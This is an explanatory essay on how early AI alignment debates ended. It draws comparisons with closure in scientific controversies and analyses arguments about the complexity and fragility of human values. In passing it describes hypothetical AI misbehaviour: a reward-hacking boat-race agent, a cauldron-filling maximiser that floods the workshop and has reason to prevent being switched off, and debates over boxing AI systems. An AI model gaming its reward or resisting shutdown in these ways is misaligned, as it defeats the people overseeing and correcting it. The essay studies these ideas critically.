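# How early disputes about AI alignment ended, and whether they ended for good reasons

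## Four questions that alignment researchers used to argue about

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who gives a machine a purpose, and cannot easily interfere with it afterwards, had better be sure the purpose is the one they really want. The phrase "alignment problem" came much later. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers in Berkeley, trace it to "Corrigibility", a paper they wrote with two colleagues in 2014. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, still found no consensus on what exactly the term covers.

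Between about 2000 and 2020, a small number of people who worried about advanced AI argued over four questions. Would such an AI understand human values? Would it stay a tool, or become an agent that acts on its own? Could people confine a dangerous one? And how much weight should alignment research give to an unusual branch of decision theory? Researchers now rarely argue about these questions in their old form. People can stop discussing a question because someone answered it, because a different question replaced it, or because those who cared about it found other work. These reasons are hard to tell apart without looking closely.

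### Arguing without a machine to test

Before 2020 nobody had an AI system general enough to settle such questions by testing it. Each program of the time did one job. In his 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave these examples of intelligent software: Google Maps, Google Search, Siri, the chess program Rybka and Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. None of them could carry out a project from start to finish, so researchers couldn't use them to learn how a system with that ability would treat its instructions.

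People reasoned from definitions, analogies and thought experiments. In the best-known thought experiment, someone gives an extremely capable AI the harmless-sounding goal of maximising a factory's paperclip output, and the reader works out what an agent that cared about nothing else would do. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is a long interview about the weaknesses of this method. Garfinkel, a research fellow at Oxford, said that most of the arguments relied on fuzzy concepts such as "optimisation power" and "goals", and he doubted that toy examples were strong evidence of anything. These arguments had drawn him into the field, and he wanted it to grow. But he thought that very little detailed writing existed beyond one book and a set of essays, and that hardly any sceptical experts had gone through the case point by point.

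Eight years earlier, Karnofsky had also found the arguments too vague to rebut tightly. He objected that a team releasing an all-powerful AI without experimenting first would be "placing the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory".

Researchers at AI companies later described the early work in similar terms. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), from Anthropic, sorted most of it into work on very specialised systems, tests of one technique on a sub-problem, and work that was "rather speculative and theoretical". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), from OpenAI, called the field's record "rather abstract". Both papers were introducing a rival approach, which gave the researchers a reason to stress the contrast. The 2023 survey was not promoting a rival approach, but it gives much the same picture. It describes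 essentially no alignment research for decades, then articles from about 2012, in a field that had yet to agree on its basic methods.

### The people and organisations

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first aim was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because the founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality (Bourgon, 2024, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*). After looking into the matter, Yudkowsky concluded that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 he turned the institute towards what he called "the Friendly AI problem". In January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, because it had sold its annual conference to Singularity University and the two names were easily confused. MIRI (2013) acknowledged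 that some supporters would complain that the new name did not explain what the institute did, but said that its market research had found this to be an advantage. Soares ran MIRI until late 2023 and then became its president. MIRI announced this change and a new focus on public policy in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Rob Bensinger handled much of its communication with outsiders.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. In its first years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, its director. AI was a side interest at first, and the early projects dealt largely with the ethics of human enhancement. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, Sandberg (2024) recalls that Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival in 2009 and found that the chapter on AI kept growing. It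 became *Superintelligence* (2014), the fullest statement of the early case for concern. While Bostrom was writing it, the institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety.

Karnofsky entered the debate from outside, because people kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute as a charity. In 2012 he explained at length why he would not recommend it. He posted the essay only on LessWrong, a forum that had grown out of a blog begun at Bostrom's institute, because he believed everyone interested would see it there. He was probably right, which shows how small the debate was. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's director, read a draft and accepted some of the complaints. He thought Karnofsky was wrong on others, such as the question of tools, but conceded that the institute had never published a clear answer. Despite the criticism,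 Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, recommended about $2.1 million for MIRI in 2019 and another $7.7 million in 2020.

The AI companies joined the debate later, although Demis Hassabis spoke at the Oxford institute's first AI conference in January 2011, when his company DeepMind was brand new. OpenAI and Anthropic were founded later. By the early 2020s, staff at all three were doing alignment research on systems their companies had built, and the companies' decisions about what to build and sell changed the circumstances in which everyone else argued.

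### The technical ideas

A **utility function** is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An AI built around such a rule estimates what each available action might lead to, multiplies the number for each outcome by its probability, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. In symbols, it chooses the action *a* for which the sum

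Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

over all outcomes *o* is largest, where P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action and U(o) is its utility. Suppose one action leads for certain to an outcome worth 6, while another has an even chance of 10 or 0. The totals are 6 and 5, so the AI takes the sure thing. Anything that the function leaves out has no effect on the sum, which is why the early writers cared so much about what went into it.

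"Utility function" is also used more loosely to mean any function that describes a system's behaviour, which causes confusion. As Karnofsky pointed out, an observer can fit such a function to any set of actions after the fact, including those of Google Maps, although no single quantity drives that program as a whole. The fit therefore doesn't show that the system contains a utility function.

In **reinforcement learning**, programmers choose a reward function, which scores what a system does, and training adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess using a score of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The reward can differ from what the programmers intended. In a simulated boat race, a program that earned points for hitting targets along the track learned to go round in circles, crashing into the same targets again and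 again. Reward is also easy to confuse with utility. Reward is a signal used during training, and the finished system may or may not have anything like a goal of obtaining it.

A **language model** starts as a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, which is trained to predict text. The network predicts the next word or part of a word in a passage, and the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the real continuation more probable. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text and has absorbed a great deal of information that no programmer wrote in by hand, but it is not yet very good at doing what a user asks.

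**Training on human feedback** deals with that. People compare several answers to the same request and mark the ones they prefer. A second network learns to predict these preferences, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly. By 2020, researchers had used the method to improve written summaries. OpenAI then applied it to models that customers were already using, and concluded in a 2022 paper that, for those customers' tasks, spending more on this training was better value than building a larger model.

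### The questions as people first put them

*Values.* As Karnofsky summarised the Singularity Institute's position, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, would probably have a utility function and be powerful enough to reshape the world to suit it. The question was how anyone could give it a function in reasonable harmony with what humans want. By 2020 Garfinkel, speaking to Lempel and colleagues, was asking something slightly different, which was why machines that could learn to recognise faces and fly helicopters would be unable to understand human preferences. His question was about what a machine can understand rather than how to get values into it, and that difference later mattered a good deal.

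*Tools.* Karnofsky imagined two programs that both calculate which action would best serve some aim. One, the tool, shows the result to a person, who can use or ignore it, while the other, the agent, carries out the action. Nearly all the software he knew could run as a tool, and he asked why a general AI should be different.

*Boxes.* Boxing means keeping an AI safe by restricting its physical and informational contact with the world, for instance by cutting it off from the internet and leaving only a text channel. The usual candidate for boxing was an oracle, an AI limited to answering questions. "Thinking inside the box" (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined this kind of AI. Researchers argued about whether the restrictions would hold if the AI were far cleverer than the guards who had to talk to it.

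*Decision theory.* On the ordinary causal view, an agent should consider only what its action will cause. Acausal decision theories also count what the choice implies about correlated choices elsewhere, even if it doesn't influence them. In the simplest case, two copies of a program face the same problem in separate rooms. Neither affects the other, but each can infer from its own choice what the other will do. MIRI studied such problems as part of Agent Foundations, its mathematical research on idealised reasoners. For other researchers, the question was whether building a safe AI required solving them first.

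### Timeline

- **2000:** Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute to speed up AI.
- **About 2003:** The institute takes up the alignment problem.
- **2005:** Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute.
- **2012:** Karnofsky raises the tool question in public. "Thinking inside the box" appears.
- **2013:** The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI and makes Agent Foundations its main research.
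- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **2017:** MIRI shifts its main effort to a more engineering-heavy programme.
- **2020:** In December Soares writes that this push has "largely failed", in words that Bourgon later quotes.
- **2021–2022:** Anthropic and OpenAI publish their papers on aligning language models. OpenAI launches ChatGPT in November 2022.
- **2023:** MIRI puts policy and public communication ahead of research, and seeks an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.
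- **2024:** Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April, after a freeze on hiring and fundraising that began in 2020.
- **2025:** Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- **2026:** Companies across many industries use AI agents, which can search the web, write software and make purchases with little supervision.

Any of the four disputes counts as "closed" if people no longer actively argue about it, even if they settled on a wrong answer or never reached one.

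## How scientific disputes come to an end

Scholars who study science have asked how older disputes ended and whether they ended for good reasons. More than thirty of them worked on this from 1978 to 1982 in the Hastings Project, an American research programme, and Engelhardt and Caplan published the results in *Scientific controversies* (1987). They used "closure" to mean the conclusion, ending or resolution of a controversy. In one chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), the philosopher Tom Beauchamp objected that this word blurs an important difference between controversies that end because people resolve the question and those that end without reaching a resolution or the truth.

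### Kinds of ending

The philosopher of science Ernan McMullin wrote the book's chapter on how controversies end. By his definition, a scientific controversy exists only while substantial parts of the scientific community see merit on both sides. Vallverdú (2005), in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, summarises the three kinds of ending McMullin described.

McMullin's first kind of ending is resolution, in which evidence and argument settle the dispute. Teams under Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally spent years competing to identify thyrotropin-releasing factor, a substance through which the brain controls the thyroid gland. *Is scientific knowledge socially constructed?* recounts how their work led to a definitive chemical structure in 1969. Later researchers could build on that structure.

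McMullin used the word "closure" only for endings that come from politics, law or ethics. The history of saccharin, the first synthetic sweetener, shows how unstable such endings can be. European governments that earned revenue from sugar banned saccharin as a health risk. All of them put saccharin back on sale when sugar ran short in the First World War, prohibited it again between the wars, and allowed it once more when sugar ran short in the Second, though the evidence about its toxicity had not changed.

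The remaining kind is abandonment, in which everyone involved forgets the question or dies. Vallverdú's example is the quarrel between the anatomists Santiago Ramón y Cajal and Camillo Golgi, who disagreed about whether the nervous system consists of separate cells or one continuous network. Neither persuaded the other, and their quarrel ended only with death. The example is imperfect, because researchers later answered the question when electron microscopes showed gaps between nerve cells.

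Beauchamp distinguished five kinds of ending. His "sound argument" closure corresponds to McMullin's resolution, and "natural death" to abandonment, although nobody has to die: researchers may simply move on to newer problems. The other three are these:

- In consensus closure, the participants accept that the results are good enough, although no single argument was decisive. Research on the children of same-sex couples, described below, ended this way.
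- In procedural closure, a dispute counts as over once people have followed a procedure designed to end it. The chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron held that very large doses of vitamin C help cancer patients. Most doctors considered the matter closed after two randomised trials at the Mayo Clinic, in 1979 and 1985, found no benefit.
- In negotiation closure, the parties agree on an ending that suits them. In 1987 the American and French governments settled a quarrel over the discovery of HIV by agreeing to share the credit and the royalties from the blood test.

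Vallverdú adds that a dispute can end by imitation, when one country copies another's decision. In 1969 the United States banned the sweetener cyclamate as a suspected cause of cancer. Within 72 hours Sweden and Finland were preparing to do the same without running any tests of their own, while Spain went on selling it. The American experiment had used a mixture of ten parts cyclamate to one part saccharin, so it could not show by itself which sweetener was responsible.

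*The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) describes two more kinds of closure, using the development of the bicycle as a case study. In rhetorical closure, someone declares a problem solved and the people concerned believe it, whether or not it is. The paper's example is bicycle advertising that promised improved safety. In closure by redefinition, a solution to one problem wins acceptance as the solution to another. John Dunlop offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, but sports cyclists weren't bothered by vibration, and many people found the tyre ugly and impractical. People stopped arguing about the tyre once it proved to be faster, without ever agreeing on whether vibration was a problem worth solving.

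### Why sociologists doubt that evidence is enough

Pinch and Bijker belonged to a movement in sociology that set out to explain true and false scientific beliefs in the same way. For example, physicists came to accept X-rays and to reject N-rays, a supposed form of radiation that a French physicist reported in 1903. On this view, a sociologist may not explain belief in X-rays by saying that X-rays exist and belief in N-rays by pointing to vanity or national pride. The sociologist must explain both by what the scientists did and how they persuaded one another.

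The best-known argument for this approach comes from a dispute over gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected them with large metal bars, which should vibrate very slightly as a wave passes. In *Gravity's Ghost*, Collins (2011) recalls interviewing scientists about the claim in 1972 and returning in 1975 to collect people's reasons for changing their minds. By 1975 no one believed Weber, who held to his claim until he died in 2000.

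Collins concluded that experimenters face a circular problem, which he called the experimenters' regress. To know whether gravitational waves are reaching the Earth, physicists need a good detector. To know whether a detector is good, they have to see whether it gives the right result, which depends on whether the waves are there. If one team sees a signal and another doesn't, each can say the other's instrument is faulty. Collins inferred that something besides the measurements, such as scientists' trust in particular colleagues, must help end the argument.

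Franklin (1999) disagreed in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, arguing that physicists can test an instrument without knowing the answer to the question they built it for. Weber's critics calibrated their bars by applying electrostatic pulses of known strength and checking that the bars responded. They also found errors in Weber's work, including a report of simultaneous signals in two sets of data that were actually from four hours apart. An account in Nautilus describes the critics' results as "far more credible" than Weber's.

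A small calculation shows why calibration helps. Suppose a physicist thinks it equally likely that a detector works or is faulty. A working detector would register a test pulse 90% of the time, and a faulty one 10% of the time. If the pulse registers, the probability that the detector works rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

and the physicist has not had to assume anything about gravitational waves.

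Collins in effect replies that people can argue about the 90%. He points out that an electrostatic pulse is only a stand-in for a gravitational wave, and that Weber could have defended himself for longer by refusing to accept it as one. He also denies ever having said that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible, so the two positions are closer than they first look. Collins is right that no experiment can force a determined opponent to give in, since there is always some assumption left to question. But that doesn't make all the remaining doubts equally reasonable. After the four-hour error, Weber's defenders needed many more unlikely assumptions than his critics did. To judge how a dispute ended, we therefore have to look at the particular arguments, and can't infer much from the fact that one side held out.

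### Measuring agreement from citations

Reading every argument takes a long time, and experts who do it often disagree about what their field has settled. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, tried to measure agreement without relying on expert judgement. They started from the sociologist Bruno Latour's comparison of an accepted fact to a black box, which people use without looking inside. If scientists have stopped fighting over a claim, their papers should no longer split into groups that mostly cite papers from the same group.

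The researchers searched for papers on a topic by keyword and mapped which papers cited which, for one period of years after another. A computer program then divided each map into communities and calculated its modularity, a measure of how separate they are. In its standard form this is

Q = Σ [ L_c / L − (d_c / 2L)² ],

where the sum runs over the communities, L is the number of links in the whole map, L_c is the number inside community *c*, and d_c is the number of link ends attached to its papers. The first term is the share of links that stay inside a community. The second is the share that would do so by chance. Take ten links and two equal camps, for which the chance share is 0.5. If eight links stay inside the camps, Q is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If only six do, Q falls to 0.1. Larger maps tend to give different values, so Shwed and Bearman also adjusted for the number of papers.

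The researchers tried the method on six claims that scientists now treat as facts, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. Divisions in the literature became less important as agreement formed. Surprisingly, the literature on smoking looked highly divided in the 1970s. The researchers used interviews to trace this to scientists who were trying to develop a safer cigarette, according to the project's report on Grantome, a database of research grants. They also examined two claims that were contested at the time, that mobile phones cause cancer and that vaccines cause autism.

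*Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman, 2012) describes three patterns in scientific disputes. Climate research followed a spiral, in which answers quickly led to new questions. Smoking research in the 1950s followed a cycle, in which scientists kept returning to old questions. Research on vaccines and autism stayed flat, as scientists kept responding to irrelevant criticism from outside.

Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected that the method treats a citation that endorses a paper the same as one that attacks it. Shwed and Bearman replied that sorting the two would require the expert judgement they were trying to avoid. That is a fair defence, but it means that a researcher who uses only the citation map can learn that a field has reached agreement and still not know what it concluded.

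Later, adams and Light (2015) applied the method in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* and dealt with this by also reading the most-cited papers. They analysed 19,430 publications. Modularity was high until the mid-1980s, fell sharply over the next ten years and then stayed low. The early papers had mixed findings, while the later ones overwhelmingly found that children of same-sex parents fare no differently from others. Because the search had also picked up many irrelevant papers, they repeated the analysis on three smaller sets of 523, 1,667 and 2,912 publications, built outwards from the references in court briefs and a medical statement. They found the same pattern, though agreement came somewhat later in the smaller sets. They stressed that such agreement is different from being correct.

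Modularity can also fall for reasons unrelated to agreement. *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida, 2026) measured which older papers researchers cite together and found that modularity declined when new fields were forming. In superstring theory, the decline coincided with the field's transformation in the mid-1980s. *The backbone of science* (2026) reports that in AI-related research, a sudden increase in papers lowered modularity by adding links between communities. In the HIV/AIDS literature, *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* found that modularity dropped sharply after two journals began labelling their articles by discipline.

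Citation analysis is particularly poorly suited to the early alignment disputes. Much of the argument, including Karnofsky's 2012 critique, took place in forum posts, comment threads and interviews, most of which journal databases leave out. A researcher could map the links between posts instead, but a link in a comment may be a courtesy, a joke or an accusation, and a few prolific writers could skew the results. Adams and Light had to drop the earliest years of the literature they studied because there were so few papers that the results varied widely.

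Citations also work differently outside journals. *Selective and deceptive citation in the construction of dueling consensuses* examined how science communicators cited research on masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The scientists' citations grouped mostly by field and method, but the communicators sorted the same research into a case for masks and a case against them. A map of the communicators' citations would show who was on which side but little about the state of the evidence. If people abandon a question altogether, there are no new citations to measure.

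### Four causes

The only way to find out why people stopped arguing in the alignment disputes is to read what they wrote and look at what else was happening at the time. The older typologies reduce to three causes that matter here, but they omit a fourth.

| Cause | What ends the dispute | Closest older type |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Results or arguments answer the question | Resolution; sound argument; some cases of consensus |
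| Reframing | A different question replaces the first | Redefinition |
| Product trends | Companies build and sell what one side described until it is the normal case | None |
| Loss of interest | People stop working on the question | Abandonment; natural death |

Procedure and negotiation played little part in ending the early disputes about alignment, because the people arguing had no agreed test and no authority that could settle the matter. Rhetorical closure can accompany any of the four causes, since anyone can announce that a problem is solved.

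Product trends fit the older lists badly. A political ending requires a decision, a negotiated one requires an agreement, and redefinition requires a new problem. A product can become normal without any of these. Many buyers choose separately, for their own reasons, and after a while the alternative seems too unusual to discuss. Pinch and Bijker's idea of stabilisation, the point at which people take a design for granted, comes closest to describing this. Rosen, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, notes that the "safety bicycle" took nineteen years to stabilise as a design with low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres.

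Women and elderly men thought the old high-wheeled bicycles dangerous, and sales gave some evidence about safety because the riders who bought a bicycle were the ones who would fall off it. Buyers are much worse judges of harm that comes late, happens rarely or falls on someone else. Decades of enormous cigarette sales showed that people wanted cigarettes, but not whether cigarettes caused cancer. Similarly, market success can determine what companies build without showing whether it is safe.

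Product trends can still be useful evidence. What companies built is the best evidence for settling a dispute about what they would build. Sales figures don't help settle a dispute about danger, but years of experience with the product might. Several of the alignment disputes mixed predictions about what companies would build with predictions about danger.

### Four checks of soundness

A closure is sound if its causes bear on the truth of the question that people originally argued about. Four checks make this easier to judge:

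1. *The question settled is the one first argued.* The air tyre fails this check, since people had argued about vibration and settled on speed.
2. *The cause of closure bears on the truth of that question.* A wartime sugar shortage has no bearing on whether saccharin is harmful.
3. *Someone answered the losing side's best argument.* It isn't enough to refute a weak version. Pauling and Cameron complained that the Mayo Clinic had not tested the treatment they proposed, and a fair verdict on vitamin C has to deal with that complaint.
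4. *The evidence covers the cases to which people apply the conclusion.* A result about rats or small doses may not hold for humans or large ones.

People can apply these checks without knowing the right answer. That is useful because knowing who won makes the winner's arguments look stronger than they did at the time, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The checks also don't reveal the right answer, because people can reach a true conclusion for bad reasons or a false one despite being careful.

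The dispute over Weber's detector ended for fairly good reasons. Physicists answered the original question, whether he had detected gravitational waves, when they agreed by 1975 that he had not shown it. The calibrations and the four-hour error bear directly on that question. Trust and reputation may have influenced some of the people Collins interviewed, but the case against Weber doesn't depend on either.

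The third check is harder. Weber replied to his critics, and physicists found his replies implausible. The objection Collins considers most promising is that an electrostatic pulse may not resemble a gravitational wave. But Weber gave up that objection by accepting the calibration, so his critics never had to answer it in full. The gap this leaves is modest, because the errors in his data would remain even if the objection were correct.

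On the fourth check, the evidence ruled out signals of the kind Weber had reported but not much weaker ones, so physicists kept looking. In a talk about what counts as direct observation, Franklin (2017) describes how measurements of a pair of orbiting stars established that gravitational radiation exists, and how the LIGO collaboration later announced the first direct detection. Anyone who had taken Weber's failure as proof that gravitational waves were undetectable would have been wrong.

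## The early argument that human values are hard to give to a machine

To judge how the dispute over human values ended, we need to know what people were claiming when it began. Readers of the early texts often treated three different claims as one, although the texts don't make all three:

- *Understanding:* even a very capable AI would fail to work out what people value.
- *Specifying:* people couldn't produce a usable function or procedure for scoring outcomes by human standards.
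- *Caring:* an AI could know what people value and still make its choices on some other basis.

### A wish that goes wrong

The best-known early statement of the argument is Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a story about a mindless machine called the "Outcome Pump". It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also set how likely a reset is for each outcome. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails only 1%, a fair coin ends up tails with odds of 99 to 1, because almost every run that lands on heads starts again.

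In the story, the user's mother is inside a burning building. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so the user shows it a photograph of her and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The device also steers away from futures in which the user presses a regret button, but here it does so by having a burning beam crush the user before they can press it.

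Each patch rules out one bad outcome but leaves countless others possible. A human rescuer wouldn't need the patches, because it would never occur to them to use an explosion. Yudkowsky then asks whether the user would sacrifice the family dog, a convicted murderer, or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue to save the mother. Most people have some answer in each case, but nobody would think to list all the answers beforehand. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

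This is a claim about specifying what one wants. The pump can't misunderstand its user, since it doesn't understand anything. Yudkowsky added a note to the essay in 2024 making this point, because by then people disagreed about what he had meant.

### Values as a long description

The essay puts the claim in terms of **Kolmogorov complexity**, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing:

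K(x) = the smallest length of any program that outputs x.

A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short description, because one line of code can print them. For a typical record of a million coin tosses, no program is much shorter than the record itself, because there are too few short programs to go around. Fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. Switching to another programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount.

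Yudkowsky holds that the complexity of human judgements is finite but large. *Complexity of value*, a reference page on LessWrong, illustrates this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake. According to *Complexity of value*, a single page of Python code couldn't encode the list. The evidence is mostly intuitive. The list has many items, they don't seem to reduce to one another, and many don't seem to have simple definitions. The page concedes that nobody can establish the thesis without first settling some questions about the nature of value. The thesis is also hard to prove mathematically. No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, so failing to find a short description doesn't prove that none exists.

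The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* entry infers that an AI with random goals would almost certainly not pursue human ones. This follows easily, because if the shortest description of human values takes 8,000 bits, random bits will match it about once in 2^8000 attempts. But nobody proposed choosing an AI's goals at random, and a short program can be enough if it has access to the missing information. For example, "Copy out this dictionary" is a short instruction that works for someone who has the dictionary. Similarly, a fairly short learning program might recover a great deal about human values from a large record of what people write and do.

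The thesis rules out giving a machine human values through a short list of rules, but leaves open the possibility that it could learn them. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) thought the problem could be solved, though not simply, and favoured an AI that would learn human values in detail and inherit them.

### The broom and the cauldron

A wrong specification would matter less if an AI stopped once its job was more or less done. Yudkowsky's 2016 Stanford talk, *AI Alignment*, and Soares's 2017 Google talk, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, both used Disney's *Fantasia* to explain why it might not stop. In the film, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water. Suppose Mickey had programmed the broom with a utility function worth 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Yudkowsky's slides contrast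 this with a human's function, which also includes −10 for a flooded workshop, +0.2 if the result is funny, −1,000 if someone dies, "and a whole lot more".

Suppose the broom has poured in enough water to be 99% sure that the cauldron is full. It can't be certain, because there might be a slow leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the present level. The table compares three things it could do next. The probabilities are made up, and the human totals use Yudkowsky's values for a full cauldron, a flood and a death.

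| Next action | Chance cauldron is full | Chance of flood | Chance of a death | Broom's total | Human's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fetch one more bucket | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.895 |
| Pour in water without end | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.9999 | −10.0001 |

The broom floods the workshop because it picks the action that scores highest under its own function. That function subtracts nothing for water, effort or damage, so any action that raises the probability of a full cauldron beats stopping, however small the gain. As Soares points out, the goal looks modest. The broom scores nothing extra for a second cauldron or more buckets, but the task is endless because the broom is maximising a probability. Being switched off would usually lower that probability, which gives a sufficiently capable broom a reason to prevent it.

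Mickey could penalise the broom for effort. Suppose the chance of failure starts at 0.01, and each extra bucket halves it but carries a penalty of 0.001. The first three extra buckets raise the chance of success by 0.005, 0.0025 and 0.00125, which are all more than the penalty, so the broom fetches them. The fourth would add only 0.000625, so the broom stops. This works if too many buckets are the only danger. To discourage every kind of damage, Mickey would need a general measure of side effects, and Yudkowsky's slides show how the obvious ones fail. Counting the things an action affects doesn't help, because gravity links every particle to every other. If an AI is instead penalised for any departure from what would have happened anyway, then after curing someone's cancer it has a reason to make sure the patient still dies.

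Treating any chance of 99% or more as complete success does not help either. The three actions in the table would then score the same, so the function would not rank stopping above the flood.

In this example, the broom could know every number in the human's column and still flood the workshop, because it doesn't use that column to choose its actions. The example assumes that the AI chooses by maximising an explicit score, which critics disputed.

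### Would a small error be fatal?

The broom's function omits nearly everything people care about. In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that even a function that omitted only one of those things could be worthless. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who quotes the argument in a 2024 essay, calls this the fragility of value. If the function left out only boredom, for example, an AI might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated for ever. Yudkowsky also suggested that if someone wrote an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began changing it at random, the value of the result would fall rapidly.

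The claim that human values are fragile is separate from the claim that they are complex. A photograph takes a long description but is still recognizable with many wrong pixels, while a four-digit PIN is short but useless if one digit is wrong. So we can't infer from the complexity of human values how accurately an AI needs to capture them.

The main argument for fragility is that a slightly wrong score can fail under strong optimisation. The score may agree well with the true one across familiar options, but an AI that searches a vastly larger set will tend to find the options where the score is most mistaken, because some of those get the highest marks. Researchers call this *extremal Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. Soares quotes a version of the argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that if the objective ignores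 some variables, the optimiser will often push them to extreme values, which is bad if people cared about one of them.

Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, since it depends on when and why the two scores diverge. He cites an objection from the researcher Katja Grace that deleting boredom altogether is a very particular kind of "slight" difference. He also points out that people differ, and that some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or with life in a machine that simulates good experiences. If every small difference were fatal, these friends' values would be as disastrous for Yudkowsky as a paperclip maximiser's. Carlsmith thinks many people, given such power, would do far better than that, which suggests that the fragility of human values has limits.

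Some readers had doubts much earlier. In the discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a commenter noted that people would happily lose some of the values evolution gave them, such as hostility to outsiders, so a faithful copy of human values might not be what anyone wants. Under *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, a post announcing the 2011 paper, another commenter argued that any efficient optimiser would show something like boredom while exploring new possibilities. Someone replied that this was like saying optimisers feel hunger whenever they need to eat. The reply is good because an AI that explores only as a means to its goals could stop when exploring no longer served them.

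The case for fragility is strongest for a single AI that optimises without limit and that nobody can correct. Carlsmith later argued, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, that developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions safely. Such an AI could have quite strange motives as long as it reliably rejected options like seizing power.

### Would a clever AI notice the mistake?

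Many critics thought that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also know what people had meant. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI whose goal depended on a neural network trained to recognise smiling faces, and that ended up covering the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In 2006 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky was assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

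Richard Loosemore, of Wells College in New York State, developed the objection at length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He considered an AI with the goal of maximising human happiness that decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. This AI knows that its reasoning can fail, because its concepts are vague, its information is incomplete and it has to cut its searches short. It also has overwhelming evidence, including its programmers' protests, that they didn't intend the drip, but it goes ahead anyway. Loosemore called the assumption behind this scenario the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thought that an intelligent system would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a version of the paper he posted on a forum, he softened "safe" to "(probably) safer".

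Rob Bensinger had answered an earlier form of this argument in 2013. He agreed that a superintelligence should understand an instruction, perhaps better than the person who gave it. But he argued that improving an AI's understanding of the world doesn't by itself change its goals. In his phrase, the genie knows, but doesn't care. Programmers can't avoid this problem by telling the AI to do what they mean, because they first have to write an early version that has doing what they mean as its goal, and they can't ask the finished superintelligence how to write it. If they did find code that made an AI care about their real intentions, he said, they would have solved the problem rather than avoided it.

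Yudkowsky had made a related point about chess in *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008). A programmer can't simply tell a processor to be a good chess player, because there is no mind inside it to receive the advice. The programmer has to build the thinking that produces good moves.

People often repeated answers they had already given each other. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a thread about Loosemore's essay, one commenter explained that the AI would listen to people's protests and correct its beliefs about what its programmers wanted, but those beliefs wouldn't affect a goal that didn't mention the programmers' wishes. Loosemore replied that an AI whose plans constantly clashed with its own knowledge would be too incompetent to outwit humanity.

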